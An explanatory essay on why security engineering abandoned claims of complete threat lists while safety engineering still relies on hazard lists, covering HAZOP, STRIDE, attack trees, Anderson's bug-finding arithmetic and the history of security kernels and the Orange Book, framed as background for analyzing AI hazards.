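# Why security engineering gave up claiming complete threat lists, and whether AI hazards should be analyzed the same way

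## What do safety and security engineers mean by a complete analysis?

Safety engineers work mainly on accidents in technical systems, such as a burst pipe or a failed brake, while security engineers work on harm that somebody intends, such as theft or sabotage. Both begin by listing what could go wrong. Safety engineers try to find every hazard that matters and then argue that the design controls each one. Security engineers have mostly stopped claiming that their lists are complete. Instead, they state which kind of attacker a system can resist, expect some attacks to succeed, and plan to limit the damage.

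Artificial intelligence (AI) fits neither safety engineering nor security engineering neatly. An AI system can cause harm because it malfunctions, because a user steers it toward harm, or because training has made it very good at reaching a target that its designers chose badly. Deciding which discipline's methods suit which of these harms first requires knowing what each discipline means by a complete analysis.

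### The basic terms

A *hazard* is a condition of a system that can lead to harm. NOPSEMA's *Hazard identification* (2025), guidance from Australia's safety regulator for offshore oil and gas, similarly defines it as "a situation with the potential for causing harm to human health or safety". Kerosene vapor mixed with air in a closed vessel is a hazard whether or not anyone intends harm.

A *threat* is a way someone could deliberately cause harm to or through a system, and a *vulnerability* is a flaw that such a person can use. At an online bank, one threat is that a thief could guess a customer's password and empty the account. A login page that allows unlimited guesses is a vulnerability. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) treats a security problem as a combination of an asset, an adversary who is after it, and a vulnerability the adversary can exploit. An *attacker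 model* states what knowledge, access, resources and time the engineer assumes the adversary has. For the bank, it might describe a criminal anywhere on the internet with rented computers and a month to spare, but no accomplice on the staff.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British defense standard quoted in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) requires that argument to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" for a given application in a given environment. A *completeness claim* is the claim that an analysis has found every hazard or threat that matters. Engineers seldom state this claim explicitly, but a safety case depends on it.

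### A valve and its hazard list

The best-known way to build a hazard list is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *HAZOP*, the chemical company ICI developed it in the early 1960s, after concluding that the quality of its design reviews depended too heavily on who took part. Other chemical companies widely adopted it after a 1974 explosion at a plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people.

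A HAZOP team has perhaps five to eight members, including the designers, the future operations manager and an independent chair. They go through the plant's piping diagram one line at a time. Someone explains what the line should do, and the chair then takes the team through a set of guide words (NO, MORE, LESS, REVERSE and so on), each naming a way the line could depart from that intention. For each departure, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow, which safeguards exist and whether they are enough.

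The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) include a worked example of an imaginary refinery that recovers kerosene from used solvent. Dirty kerosene flows by gravity into a distillation column through a valve, V0, which holds the flow at a preset rate. A second valve, V1, feeds natural gas to the furnace that supplies the heat. The team first considers "high flow" through V0, which a fault in the flow controller could cause. The liquid level in the column would rise and the temperature would fall. The heater would work harder until it reached its limit, then the liquid would flood a pipe and the column would stop. No safeguard exists, so the team recommends a high-flow alarm that does not depend on the controller. "Low flow" is harmless because the equipment can cope with it.

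Some of the later entries describe more serious hazards. If the condenser loses its cooling water, pressure builds up in the column, so the team adds an alarm that also shuts V1. When the column cools after a shutdown, it can suck in air through a vent, and at the next start-up that air can form an explosive mixture with kerosene vapor. The remedy is a steady bleed of nitrogen. The team also proposes a surge tank to give the hot heating oil room to expand, but this creates a new hazard because the tank needs a vent, moisture can condense in the oil, and wet oil can cause a steam explosion when it is reheated. The study ends with thirteen recommendations.

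The refinery's engineers can now argue that they have a safeguard for each hazard on the list, that each safeguard is good enough, and that the plant is therefore safe enough. The conclusion does not follow without one more premise, which is that the list omits nothing important. A little arithmetic shows how much depends on it. Let f₁ to fₙ be the yearly frequencies with which the *n* listed hazards still cause an accident despite their safeguards, and let fᵤ be the frequency for everything the team missed. The true accident frequency is

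F = f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ + fᵤ

Better safeguards for the listed hazards reduce the first *n* terms but do not necessarily reduce the last. Suppose a team lists ten hazards, each expected to cause one accident every 100,000 years, or one every 10,000 years in total. If the team has overlooked a single hazard that causes an accident every 500 years, the true accident frequency is 21 times the figure in the safety case.

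Official guidance therefore sets a high standard. NOPSEMA reminds operators that Australian law requires the safety case for an offshore platform to identify "all hazards having the potential to cause a major accident event", meaning an event that could kill several people. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Hazard Log* makes the running record of hazards the primary source of the safety case's arguments. The New South Wales Department of Planning says that guide words ensure a team explores "every conceivable way" in which operation could depart from the design.

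That last claim is partly right. A flow can be absent, too large, too small, reversed, contaminated or incomplete, and the guide word OTHER THAN covers anything else. The guide words therefore cover nearly all possible departures by definition, but the team still has to think of the causes. The UK Ministry of Defence credits guide words with "complete coverage of all possible problems", yet its list of the method's drawbacks includes that it concentrates on single failures and can miss combinations of events. The refinery example covers only normal running, and the department acknowledges that a full study of start-up and shutdown might call for more changes.

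Practitioners therefore hedge their claims of completeness. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Hazard Identification and Analysis* (2021) sets the aim of finding all "credible" hazards and has engineers combine several techniques to "maximise the proportion of hazards identified", which implies that they may miss some. Engineers have to justify their choice of techniques in the safety case. They can defend only a weaker completeness claim, that competent people searched systematically and whatever they missed is probably rare. For accidents this is often reasonable, because controllers fail and seals wear out at rates that don't depend on what the team wrote down, and long experience with similar plants gives some idea of how large fᵤ can be.

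### A negative kind of requirement

The classic account of why security is harder is *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder. They dealt with machines that many people used at once, so an intruder might well be an otherwise legitimate user. They wrote that a secure system has to prevent all unauthorized use of information, which is "a negative kind of requirement". To prove that a system meets it, an engineer must show that the designers anticipated every possible threat.

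One of their examples is an airline's booking system. A reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers they can name, but the airline may not want that agent to print the whole passenger list. The first half is a positive requirement, which a tester can check by making and canceling a booking. The second half requires that no sequence of actions open to the agent ends with a printed list. Failed attempts to print the list don't prove this, however many there are, because the next attempt may work.

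Even a single question of this kind can quickly lead to many others. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether there is any way a user named O'Hara could get at file X. To answer, one has to check whether O'Hara has access to the file, whether O'Hara can change the record of who has access, whether O'Hara can change the record of who may change that record, and so on.

Safety is a negative requirement too. "The column must not explode" also covers every possible course of events, so the negative form alone does not separate safety from security. A footnote in the same paper separates them more clearly by distinguishing accidents from deliberate attacks. Saltzer and Schroeder note that some authors use the word "protection" for mechanisms that guard against mistakes, including ones that a user could bypass on purpose. The case for such mechanisms is that careful design can make *accidental* bypass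 as unlikely as one likes. Saltzer and Schroeder call them "often essential", but think it ill-advised to rely on one against a systematic attack by another user, and see little value as protection in a mechanism that people can deliberately bypass.

Suppose the refinery's flow controller on V0 fails once in ten years and the high-flow alarm fails to sound one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, an unnoticed flood happens once in a thousand years, and a second independent alarm of the same quality makes it once in a hundred thousand. A saboteur with access to the control room can open V0 and disconnect both alarms in an afternoon. The reliability figures are still correct, but they measure only how often the equipment fails by itself, which no longer determines how likely a flood is.

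Lin and colleagues give an example from communications. To catch errors from a noisy line, a sender attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and the receiver computes it again and compares. A 32-bit checksum lets a randomly garbled message through about once in four billion times, and each additional bit halves the chance. But a checksum doesn't protect against someone who alters the message on purpose, because that person can compute a new checksum for the altered text. The sender and receiver can detect deliberate changes by using a code that depends on a secret key they share. The strength of that code rests on the assumption that the attacker does not have the key.

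Saltzer and Schroeder also had an early form of the attacker model. Their "work factor" principle compares the resources needed to defeat a mechanism with the resources of the attacker. For example, there are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible four-letter passwords. Someone typing one every ten seconds would need about 53 days to try them all, which may be protection enough, but a computer trying a million a second would finish in under half a second. Whether the password is adequate therefore depends on who is attacking. They acknowledged that the idea has limits, because attackers can defeat many mechanisms only indirectly, for instance by finding a mistake in the program, and nobody can reliably estimate how long such a search will take.

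They admitted that "no one knows how to build a system without flaws", so instead of a proof they offered eight design principles. One of these, fail-safe defaults, addresses incomplete lists. Under this principle, designers list what the system should permit and refuse everything else, rather than list what it should forbid and allow everything else. Either list will have gaps, but a missing permission locks out a legitimate user, who complains and brings the mistake to light, whereas a missing prohibition lets an intruder in, possibly without anyone noticing. The principle makes omissions much less dangerous, though it doesn't make the list more complete.

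### The two patterns compared

The *safety pattern* is to list the hazards, estimate how often each arises and show that the design controls each one. The *security pattern* is to state which attacker the system resists, assume that some attacks will succeed, and plan to detect and contain them and repair the damage. The table simplifies both patterns.

| | Safety pattern | Security pattern |
|---|---|---|
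| **Source of harm** | Faults, wear, human error, natural events | People who intend harm and choose how to cause it |
| **Use of probability** | Engineers estimate a frequency for each hazard | Engineers plan for the worst that the stated attacker could do |
| **Role of the list** | Foundation of the argument; a missing hazard is a hole in it | Working aid; engineers expect gaps |
| **Kind of evidence** | Failure records, reliability tests, an analysis of each hazard | Attacks that skilled people tried without success; proofs under stated assumptions |
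| **How long the evidence stays valid** | Until the system, its use or its surroundings change | Until someone finds a new attack, even if the system has not changed |
| **Response to failure** | Find the cause, add it to the list, control it | Contain the damage, repair the flaw, expect another attempt by another route |

Several of these contrasts come from Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*. They observe that accident risks stay fairly stable once identified, so engineers with enough data can estimate the probabilities of common faults, though a rare surprise remains possible. Attackers, by contrast, keep changing their methods, and they can search for a gap and use it at will. A failure that would happen by chance one time in a million may therefore happen every time for an attacker who controls the route to it. The standard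 of evidence also differs, so in AI security research a single attack that gets past a proposed defense is often enough to discredit it, whereas a safety measure that removes most accidents counts as a success.

In practice, engineers separate safety from security less sharply than these patterns suggest. The UK Ministry of Defence expects hazard analysts to cover "predictable misuse", and Saltzer and Schroeder list redundant circuits, a standard safety device, as a security technique. An attack can also end the way an accident does, as when someone takes over a car's controls remotely and crashes it. Lin and colleagues point out that an emergency shutdown system itself needs protection against tampering. Chinese and Russian each have one word for both safety and security.

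Despite the overlap, work in one field does not replace work in the other. American medical device makers already had to follow a risk management framework for safety, but in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration found it necessary to issue separate guidance telling them to consider cybersecurity. Qi and colleagues add that Congress made this a legal requirement in 2022.

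## Why does an attacker who adapts defeat a list of threats?

A list that covers 99 percent of the ways a system can fail protects well against accidents but much less well against an attacker.

Suppose a system has 1,000 failure routes, meaning sequences of events that end in harm, and each occurs by chance once in a million ordinary uses. An accident then happens about once in 1,000 uses. If engineers list and close 990 of the routes, the ten they missed cause an accident about once in 100,000 uses. This incomplete list cuts the accident rate by a factor of 100.

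An attacker who knows one of the ten open routes can trigger it at every use instead of waiting for chance, so the one-in-100,000 accident rate no longer applies. Closing the listed routes does force an attacker to search for an open one. If the attacker can try the 1,000 routes one by one in random order, the first open one turns up after about 91 tries on average (1,001/11). If the engineers close nine of the last ten routes, the accident rate falls by another factor of ten, to one in a million, but the average search grows only to about 500 tries (1,001/2). The attacker has to search only once and can then reuse, sell or publish the route until somebody closes it.

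Real failure routes aren't numbered, and a defender may notice an attacker who makes hundreds of attempts. But a real attacker can skip routes that everyone knows are closed.

### Paddy and Brian

Defenders can search too, and they often have far more people and money. The computer scientist Ross Anderson calculated how much this helps in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). In his example, Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to steal a list of informers from the British Army's computer. Brian works for the army and has to learn of the computer's bugs before Paddy does. Anderson supposes that the software, a large product such as Windows 2000, has a million bugs, and that a tester runs into each one only once in a billion hours on average.

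Paddy, the attacker, has a day job and can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, the defender, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and information from allied governments, which together give him the equivalent of 10 million hours of testing a year. If the software has a million bugs and each turns up once in a billion hours of testing, testers find one bug every 1,000 hours. Paddy therefore finds one in his first year, and Brian finds about 10,000. But that is only 1 percent of the total, so the chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug is about 1 percent.

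Anderson printed 100,000 bugs and a 10 percent chance of finding a particular bug, which would require 100 million hours of testing. This error favors Brian, so it understates Anderson's case. The table gives the results for several amounts of testing, using 1 − e^(−t/1,000,000,000) as the chance that *t* hours of testing find a particular bug.

| Brian's testing hours | Multiple of Paddy's 1,000 hours | Bugs Brian finds | Chance that Brian has Paddy's bug |
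|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10,000 | about 10,000 | 1% |
| 100 million | 100,000 | about 95,000 | 10% |
| 1 billion | 1 million | about 630,000 | 63% |
| 3 billion | 3 million | about 950,000 | 95% |

More time doesn't help Brian either. After ten years Paddy has about ten bugs, and Brian needs to have found all of them. Even with 100 million hours a year, Brian would have a 63 percent chance of knowing any given bug but only about a 1 percent chance of knowing all ten.

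Anderson considered some ways to help the defender. If only 1 percent of the bugs matter for security, Paddy needs about 100 helpers to find one a year, but Brian's chance of having found the same one is still 1 percent. A more promising remedy is to remove many bugs with a single fix. If half of the security bugs are stack overflows, in which a program writes more data into a piece of memory than fits there, a new compiler might eliminate them all. Designers could also make the security-critical part of the system so small that testers can find every bug in it. Anderson doubted that this would happen soon, because it would make work harder for the application developers whom software companies want to attract.

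The calculation depends on there being a great many bugs, so removing a whole class of bugs or shrinking the critical part helps by leaving fewer to find. It also assumes that all bugs are equally hard to find and that Paddy and Brian search at random. If some bugs were much easier to find than others, both men would tend to find those first, and Brian's chances would improve.

Brady, Anderson and Ball's *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, first presented in 1996, allows for some bugs being harder to find than others. If a random test triggers a bug with probability *E*, the bug survives *t* tests with probability e^(−Et). Testing therefore quickly removes the bugs that are triggered often, so those that remain are rarely triggered. For a large program, the paper derives that the chance of the next test failing falls roughly as k/t, where *k* is a constant for that program, while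 the number of remaining bugs falls only as N₀ − k log t, where N₀ is the number at the start.

For a program with k = 100, going from 10,000 tests to 100,000 cuts the failure rate from one in 100 to one in 1,000 but removes only about 230 bugs. Going to a million tests cuts the rate to one in 10,000 and removes about 230 more. The program is now 100 times more reliable for ordinary users, but an attacker has only about 460 fewer bugs to look for, perhaps out of many thousands. Brady and colleagues also observed that when a team passes its tested software to a new tester, that person often finds several important bugs quite quickly, because different testers look in different places. An attacker is in much the same position as the new tester.

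### What makes a source of harm adaptive

An attacker differs from a worn seal or a faulty flow controller in three ways. The safety engineer adds up the frequencies of the listed hazards and of whatever the team missed, and each of these differences undermines a different part of that sum.

1. *It selects among failure routes.* In the sum, a missed hazard matters in proportion to how often it arises. An attacker can pick the rarest route of all if it happens to be open, so its frequency in ordinary use says little about the danger.
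2. *It responds to the safeguards.* A better seal on one pipe does not make the other pipes leak. An attacker who meets a good lock may try the window, so reducing one term can increase another.
3. *It learns across attempts.* A valve that fails today is no better at failing tomorrow. A failed break-in can show the attacker which defenses exist and how they react, which makes the next attempt more likely to succeed. The frequencies then change over time, and a quiet record is weaker evidence about the future.

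These properties come in degrees. A criminal who tries the same list of stolen passwords on thousands of websites, and moves on regardless of the result, hardly adapts. A bank can plan for that traffic almost as it plans for bad weather. None of the properties requires intent. When a patient takes an antibiotic, any resistant bacteria survive and multiply, so the infection changes in response to the treatment even though no bacterium is trying to defeat it.

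### What threat lists are still for

Security engineers still write threat lists. The best-known scheme for doing so began as an internal Microsoft memo. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, asked every product team to look for six kinds of threat, whose initials spell STRIDE:

- spoofing, or posing as another user;
- tampering with data;
- repudiation, or acting in a way that one can later deny;
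- information disclosure;
- denial of service, or making a system unusable;
- elevation of privilege, or gaining rights that one should not have.

The memo then describes threats that software alone cannot fully address, such as a rogue administrator or an intruder with physical access to the machine. Kohnfelder and Garg asked teams to say which of these threats their product did not address, and why.

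By 2008 Microsoft had turned the six categories into a routine. According to Shostack's *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, a team first draws a diagram of the system, typically with 10 to 150 elements such as programs, databases and the data flows between them. The team then checks each element against the kinds of threat that usually affect it. For a data flow, these are tampering, disclosure and denial of service. Two of Shostack's colleagues had worked out the pairings from flaws already found in software, so the method relies on past experience. Shostack did not claim that the list applied everywhere.

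The routine was meant for engineers with little security training. Microsoft had earlier advised them to "think like an attacker", which Shostack found meant nothing to many of them. He compares it to asking a security expert to think like a professional chef. A list at least gives these engineers somewhere to start. The categories overlap, as Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* concedes, but each has standard remedies, so classifying a threat helps an engineer fix it. Microsoft's *Threat modeling from the front lines* (2012) reports that its author, a consultant, found insecure design decisions at every customer where he had built a threat model.

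*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2013), the first empirical study of STRIDE, examined how much such a list catches. Over three successive years of a university course, 57 final-year master's students in 14 teams analyzed a system for publishing digital newspapers. They had a 50-page description of the system and STRIDE's catalog of threats, arranged in 12 trees. In the first two years the system had no security controls, and in the third the students added some before they began. Security experts then decided which threats in the catalog applied to the system and checked each team's report against them.

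In the first two years, the average team correctly identified 21 threats, overlooked 39 and reported five that were wrong. Across the whole study, teams missed 64 to 69 percent of the applicable threats, and 19 to 24 percent of the threats they reported were incorrect. Results varied widely, from a team that found 53 threats and missed two to one that found eight and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more. The students rated the method as fairly easy, and Scandariato and colleagues had the impression that the students did not realize how much they had overlooked.

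Professionals might do better than students, and other systems might give other results. A more basic limitation is that the experts counted misses against STRIDE's own catalog. A threat absent from the catalog could not count as missed, and if a team had thought of one, the experts would have marked it as an error. The study therefore measures how well people work through a known list but not what the list leaves out, which is where an adaptive attacker may look.

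Even a list that misses most threats can turn up flaws worth fixing, and the exercise seems to have improved the students' designs. The four third-year teams wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. Beforehand, they all assumed that the system had some way of checking who its users were. Afterwards, they asked for hard-to-guess passwords, sessions that expire and monitoring of suspicious log-ins. With four teams and no comparison group, this is only suggestive, but it fits the consultant's experience.

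Other lists help engineers compare attacks. Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) puts the attacker's goal at the top of a tree, with the ways of reaching it branching out below. If the branches are alternatives, the attack costs as much as the cheapest one, and if the attacker needs all of them, their costs are added together. In the paper's example of opening a safe, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe somebody who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person more and the price of a bribe rises to $80,000, the cost of the attack rises only to $60,000, because hiring thugs to make threats is now cheaper than bribery.

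The same rule explains why one forgotten attack can change the whole result, whereas a forgotten hazard adds only its own frequency to the accident rate. The cost of attacking a system is the cost of the cheapest attack. If the safe also opens with a factory code that anyone can buy for $500, the attack costs $500, however carefully the owner priced the bribes and the thugs. An attack tree therefore gives only an upper limit on the cost of the cheapest attack, even if every price in it is right. Schneier advises passing the tree to other people for additions, possibly over several months, and accepts that it may still be missing an attack.

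An attack tree is still useful because it shows where more protection would be wasted. Schneier drew one for PGP, a program that encrypts e-mail. Users worried about whether their encryption keys should be 1,024 or 2,048 bits long, but the tree included much easier ways to read a message that a longer key wouldn't prevent, such as secretly recording what the victim types.

Practitioners now present threat lists as unfinished. Fifteen of them, including Shostack and Wuyts, wrote the Threat Modeling Manifesto (*What is threat modeling?*), which reduces threat modeling to four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did "a good enough job". The fifteen value refining a threat model continuously over delivering it once. In its *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), W3C similarly asks people who develop web standards to record "known threats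 and responses". The Dutch cybersecurity center, NCSC, sets the goal in its threat modeling report (2025) as software that is "secure enough" for its use.

### Can the demands ever shrink?

Threat lists grow as people discover new attacks, and the list of recommended defenses grows with them. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that no evidence can make the list of defenses shorter. He starts from the asymmetry that Saltzer and Schroeder's booking system illustrated: a successful break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure.

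The claim that a system must have X to be secure is unfalsifiable, because refuting it would take a secure system without X, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. But a single successful attack on a system with X refutes the claim that X is enough. Evidence can therefore show that a defender needs more measures but never that a measure was unnecessary, so the demands on defenders only rise.

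Herley gives the example of his own password at a major online retailer, six lowercase letters that he had used for fifteen years without incident. This doesn't refute the rule that passwords must be longer, because someone might guess his next year. Mathematical proofs of security have the same problem, because they rest on assumptions about the attacker. A successful attack will expose a wrong assumption that an attacker *cannot* do something, but nothing will expose a wrong assumption that an attacker *can*, so users remain burdened by protection they don't need.

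Following security advice can take an absurd amount of effort. Using a different password for every account protects the other accounts when a thief steals one password. Herley cites a calculation that someone who does this for 100 accounts, with passwords of 40 random bits each, must memorize 4,000 bits for the passwords and about 525 more for which password belongs to which account. Together, that is equivalent to memorizing the first 1,362 digits of pi. In the IEEE interview *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime's Impact and Cybersecurity's Effectiveness* (2017), he said that experts had taken decades to discover that much of their password advice was wrong.

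The obvious reply is that security comes in degrees. Schneier (2016), in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, agreed with Herley that nobody can show a system to be secure, but said defenders can still compare measures by what they cost and how much they help, although this is difficult. A reader of his blog added that one should ask whom a system is insecure against, "your neighbor or the NSA?" Schneier had written in 1999 that "security" means little unless one specifies from whom and for how long.

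Herley already dealt with part of this reply in his paper. Suppose someone claims only that changing passwords regularly *improves* security, and researchers find that people who do so suffer just as many break-ins as people who don't. Supporters of the rule can answer that it is a backup, like lifeboats, which make no difference until the ship sinks. They can also say that attackers have an easier route for now and will turn to old passwords later, or that the attack is so rare, say one user in a million each year, that the study was too small to detect a benefit. Any of these answers may be correct, but if supporters can always fall back on one of them, no result will ever count against the rule. Herley therefore wants them to state beforehand under what conditions a measure should make a visible difference. In the comments on Schneier's post, he agreed that people should study costs and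 outcomes more, but he objected to the phrase "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" because it can excuse any lack of improvement.

Specifying the attacker and the time period largely solves the problem. Herley's proof allows for this, since it applies to predictions of harm that set no time limit. No observation could refute "Passwords must have more than six letters", but a shop that allows five guesses an hour can check the prediction that strangers will guess more six-letter passwords than ten-letter ones over the next year. The answer holds only for that kind of attacker and that year, and doesn't cover a thief who steals the shop's whole password file.

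The upward ratchet is also weaker in practice than the logic implies. Schneier notes that it operates where budgets or processing speed don't limit it, and experts did eventually change their minds about passwords. But a tight budget only forces a defender to drop something, without showing which measure was useless.

Another of Schneier's readers remarked that the argument works equally well with "safety" in place of "security". The logic holds, because safety is a negative requirement too. But safety engineers can instead claim a rate, such as one flooded column per thousand years of operation, and a run of floods across many similar plants would refute it. They can also remove an alarm from some plants and compare the records, because flow controllers do not fail more often when the alarm is gone. A security team that removes a measure and sees no extra break-ins over the following year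 has learned less, since attackers may not yet have found the gap.

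## Did security engineers ever expect completeness, and why did they give it up?

Security engineers once expected completeness, and for about twenty years the US military paid many of them to pursue it. They gave up trying to list every attack quite early. Instead, they hoped to prove mathematically that no attack of a certain kind could succeed, including attacks nobody had thought of. The proofs covered less than the engineers had hoped, and few customers bought the systems that came with proofs.

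### Secrets on a shared machine

The effort began with time-sharing, which let people at separate terminals use one computer at the same time. Until then, a military site could keep its computer in a locked vault and run one job after another. Time-sharing was much more efficient, but it put different users' data in the same memory. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command mostly moved unclassified cargo and passengers, and occasionally flew classified missions with the same planes and crews. According to Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, by 1970 the command wanted to handle both kinds of work on one computer that people without security clearances could also use.

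A Pentagon task force had just advised that existing technology could not make such a system secure. In *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, the task force's chairman, the computer scientist Willis Ware (1970), also called for an independent group to keep probing a system for weaknesses.

The Air Force wanted a solution as well as a warning, so one of its officers, Major Roger Schell, commissioned a second panel. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, by the consultant James Anderson (1972), reported the panel's findings. Designers of commercial computers had assumed that any apparent violation would be an accident, so their controls only limited the damage from errors. The panel was worried about a malicious user with a legitimate account who writes programs to seize control of the machine. It wrote that computer security against such a user is an issue of "completeness". Designers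 have to build in every necessary control from the start.

### Penetrate and patch

The usual alternative was *penetrate and patch*, in which a team attacked the system, the designers repaired the holes it found, and the process repeated. The military called these teams tiger teams and gave them ordinary accounts with access to a small part of the data. Schell (1979), who took part in such tests, reports in *Computer Security* that the team found serious weaknesses within hours or days every time.

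On an IBM computer that held sensitive Air Force purchasing information, the team asked for the password file by name and the machine printed it. At the Pentagon, an operating system called GCOS left a copy of some passwords in memory, where a user could easily print them. An organization that handled intelligence data then worked hard to repair GCOS, but a tiger team got around the repairs and could read everything on the machine and classified data on connected computers. When the military chose GCOS for a major command system, supporters assured users that it would be secure because the contract said so. The evaluators found so many deep flaws that they judged GCOS impossible to secure.

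Multics, a system designed with security as a basic goal, was the best Schell encountered. It checked whether a user was entitled to make a request before carrying it out, but the user could change the request after the check. The team also broke in and added a trap door, a hidden way past the checks, to the master copy kept by Honeywell, the manufacturer. It took up fewer than 10 instructions out of 100,000. Honeywell could not find the trap door even after learning that it existed and how it worked, and sent it to every Multics site. Honeywell later corrected all the flaws the team had reported, but the corrections created a new flaw, which the team used to break in again.

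Patching therefore had no natural end. New testers found holes that earlier teams had missed, and the repairs were likely to contain mistakes too. An attacker could also practice on a similar computer elsewhere without risking detection.

Failed attacks could not settle the matter either, as with the airline's booking system, and Anderson pointed out that the result of an attack also depends heavily on who is on the attacking team. Testing every possible input would settle it, but a program that reads just three 32-bit numbers has 2⁹⁶ possible inputs, which would take about 2.5 trillion years to test at a billion per second.

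The Multics evaluators came to the same view of testing in 1974. They thought that an improved Multics could serve fairly trustworthy users, but that designers would have to rebuild it around a "security kernel" before opening it to anyone else.

### Proof in place of a list

A security kernel is a small core of the operating system that every other program must go through to reach any data. It must check every access, other programs must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for engineers to analyze and test completely. If the kernel is correct, the rest of the software can contain any number of mistakes, or even trap doors, without exposing secrets. By 1974 the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor to the Air Force, had a trial kernel running, with about 1,000 instructions in some 20 subroutines.

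To prove a kernel secure, engineers first needed an exact definition of security. The most influential one came from two MITRE researchers, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, and MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, trace its history. It had two main rules:

- *No read up.* A program may not read data classified above its user's clearance.
- *No write down.* A program with access to secret data may not write to a file with a lower classification.

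The second rule was new. The military trusted people with clearances not to copy secrets into unclassified documents, but a program might do so without its user's knowledge. Engineers used the term "Trojan horse" for a program that does a useful job while secretly doing harm.

The proof works by induction. It assumes that the system's starting state, s₀, obeys both rules. Engineers then show, for each kind of request the kernel can grant, that granting it in a state that obeys the rules always leads to another state that obeys them. Every later state (s₁, s₂ and so on) therefore obeys the rules too, however many requests an attacker makes and in whatever order.

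This meant engineers no longer had to list every attack, which nobody can do. They had to list only the kernel's 20 subroutines, which its designers knew because they wrote them. A Trojan horse that nobody has imagined still has to use one of those subroutines to reach a file. Schell therefore called the kernel design "penetration-proof", even against attacks "that the kernel designers never contemplated".

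### What the proofs could not cover

In 1976 the computer scientists Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no general method can check every access-control system. Their result applies to questions like the one Saltzer and Schroeder asked about O'Hara and file X. A table can represent such a system, with a row for each user, a column for each file, and that user's rights to that file in each cell. A set of rules determines how users may change the table, for instance by creating a file or passing on a right. Checking the system means determining whether any sequence of permitted changes can put a right in a cell where it does not belong.

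Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed that such rules can imitate any computer program, so that the right leaks only if the program eventually stops. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. So no algorithm can tell, for every access-control system, whether a right will leak. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote the conclusion that there is "no hope of finding an algorithm" for the general case. A computer that tries longer and longer sequences of changes will eventually find a leak if one exists, but it may search forever if none does.

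Some systems are still easy to check. If the rules never create new users or files, the table has a limited number of states. With three users, four files and two kinds of right, it has 24 yes-or-no entries. That allows at most 2²⁴ (about 17 million) states, and a computer can check them all. Designers can also choose rules with a proof in mind, as Bell and LaPadula did.

A more stubborn problem was that a proof covers only what its model describes, and real computers pass information in other ways too. Suppose a top-secret program and an uncleared program can both open the same unclassified file. The top-secret program may read the file but not write to it, and while it is reading, the computer blocks the other program from writing. The top-secret program can send a one by reading the file and a zero by not reading it. At one bit a second, it could pass on a 64-bit, eight-character password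 in about a minute.

Engineers call this a *covert channel*. In the 1970s they found that they could not remove every covert channel from a shared computer, and that blocking known ones often made the machine much slower. The developers of a kernel for IBM's System/370 computers concluded that the best they could do was to reduce the channels to "acceptable bandwidths", so they stopped claiming that secrets could not leak and claimed only that leaks would be slow.

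The rules also needed exceptions. Printer software has to read top-secret documents and also send unclassified ones to an ordinary printer, but the second rule forbids a program from doing both. Engineers exempted such programs and then had to prove separately that each exemption was justified.

Even the definition of security was open to dispute. In 1985 John McLean, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, described an imaginary system that responds to any request by moving every user and file to the lowest classification. He claimed that this system satisfied Bell and LaPadula's theorem although it was obviously insecure. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, whether the example refutes Bell and LaPadula's model is controversial. Either way, a proof that a system is secure cannot show that the definition it relies on is the right one.

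### The rise and fall of the Orange Book

The Air Force canceled its main kernel project in 1976. The Department of Defense soon decided to grade the systems that computer companies sold instead of commissioning secure ones. It published its criteria, known as the Orange Book, in 1983. The grades ran from D, for minimal protection, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. A C2 system let users control access to their own files and recorded what they did. From B1 upward, a system also had to enforce military classifications. For A1, the company had to show, partly by formal proof, that the system's design followed a mathematical model of security.

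Even A1 did not require a proof that the program followed the design. Officials had expected to add a class A2 that would require one, but they never did, because proving code was too slow. On one early project, specialists verified between two and six lines a day. At that rate, the roughly 10,000 lines of Pascal in the first A1 kernel would have taken one specialist between 7 and 20 years. The whole field probably had fewer than 200 specialists.

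Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, two experts on automated proof, said that verifying a design and then trusting the program was a "travesty of mathematical proof." Peter Neumann, who had led work on a provably secure operating system, thought it made sense to start with the design, because a proof of the code is worthless if the design is wrong. He added that by the time anyone had evaluated a whole system, its manufacturer would be three or four versions ahead.

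The Orange Book expected companies to begin at C2 and work their way up, but few did. Lipner lists 76 evaluations completed between 1984 and 1998, some of them for successive versions of the same product. Sixty were at C2 or B1, and only four were at A1.

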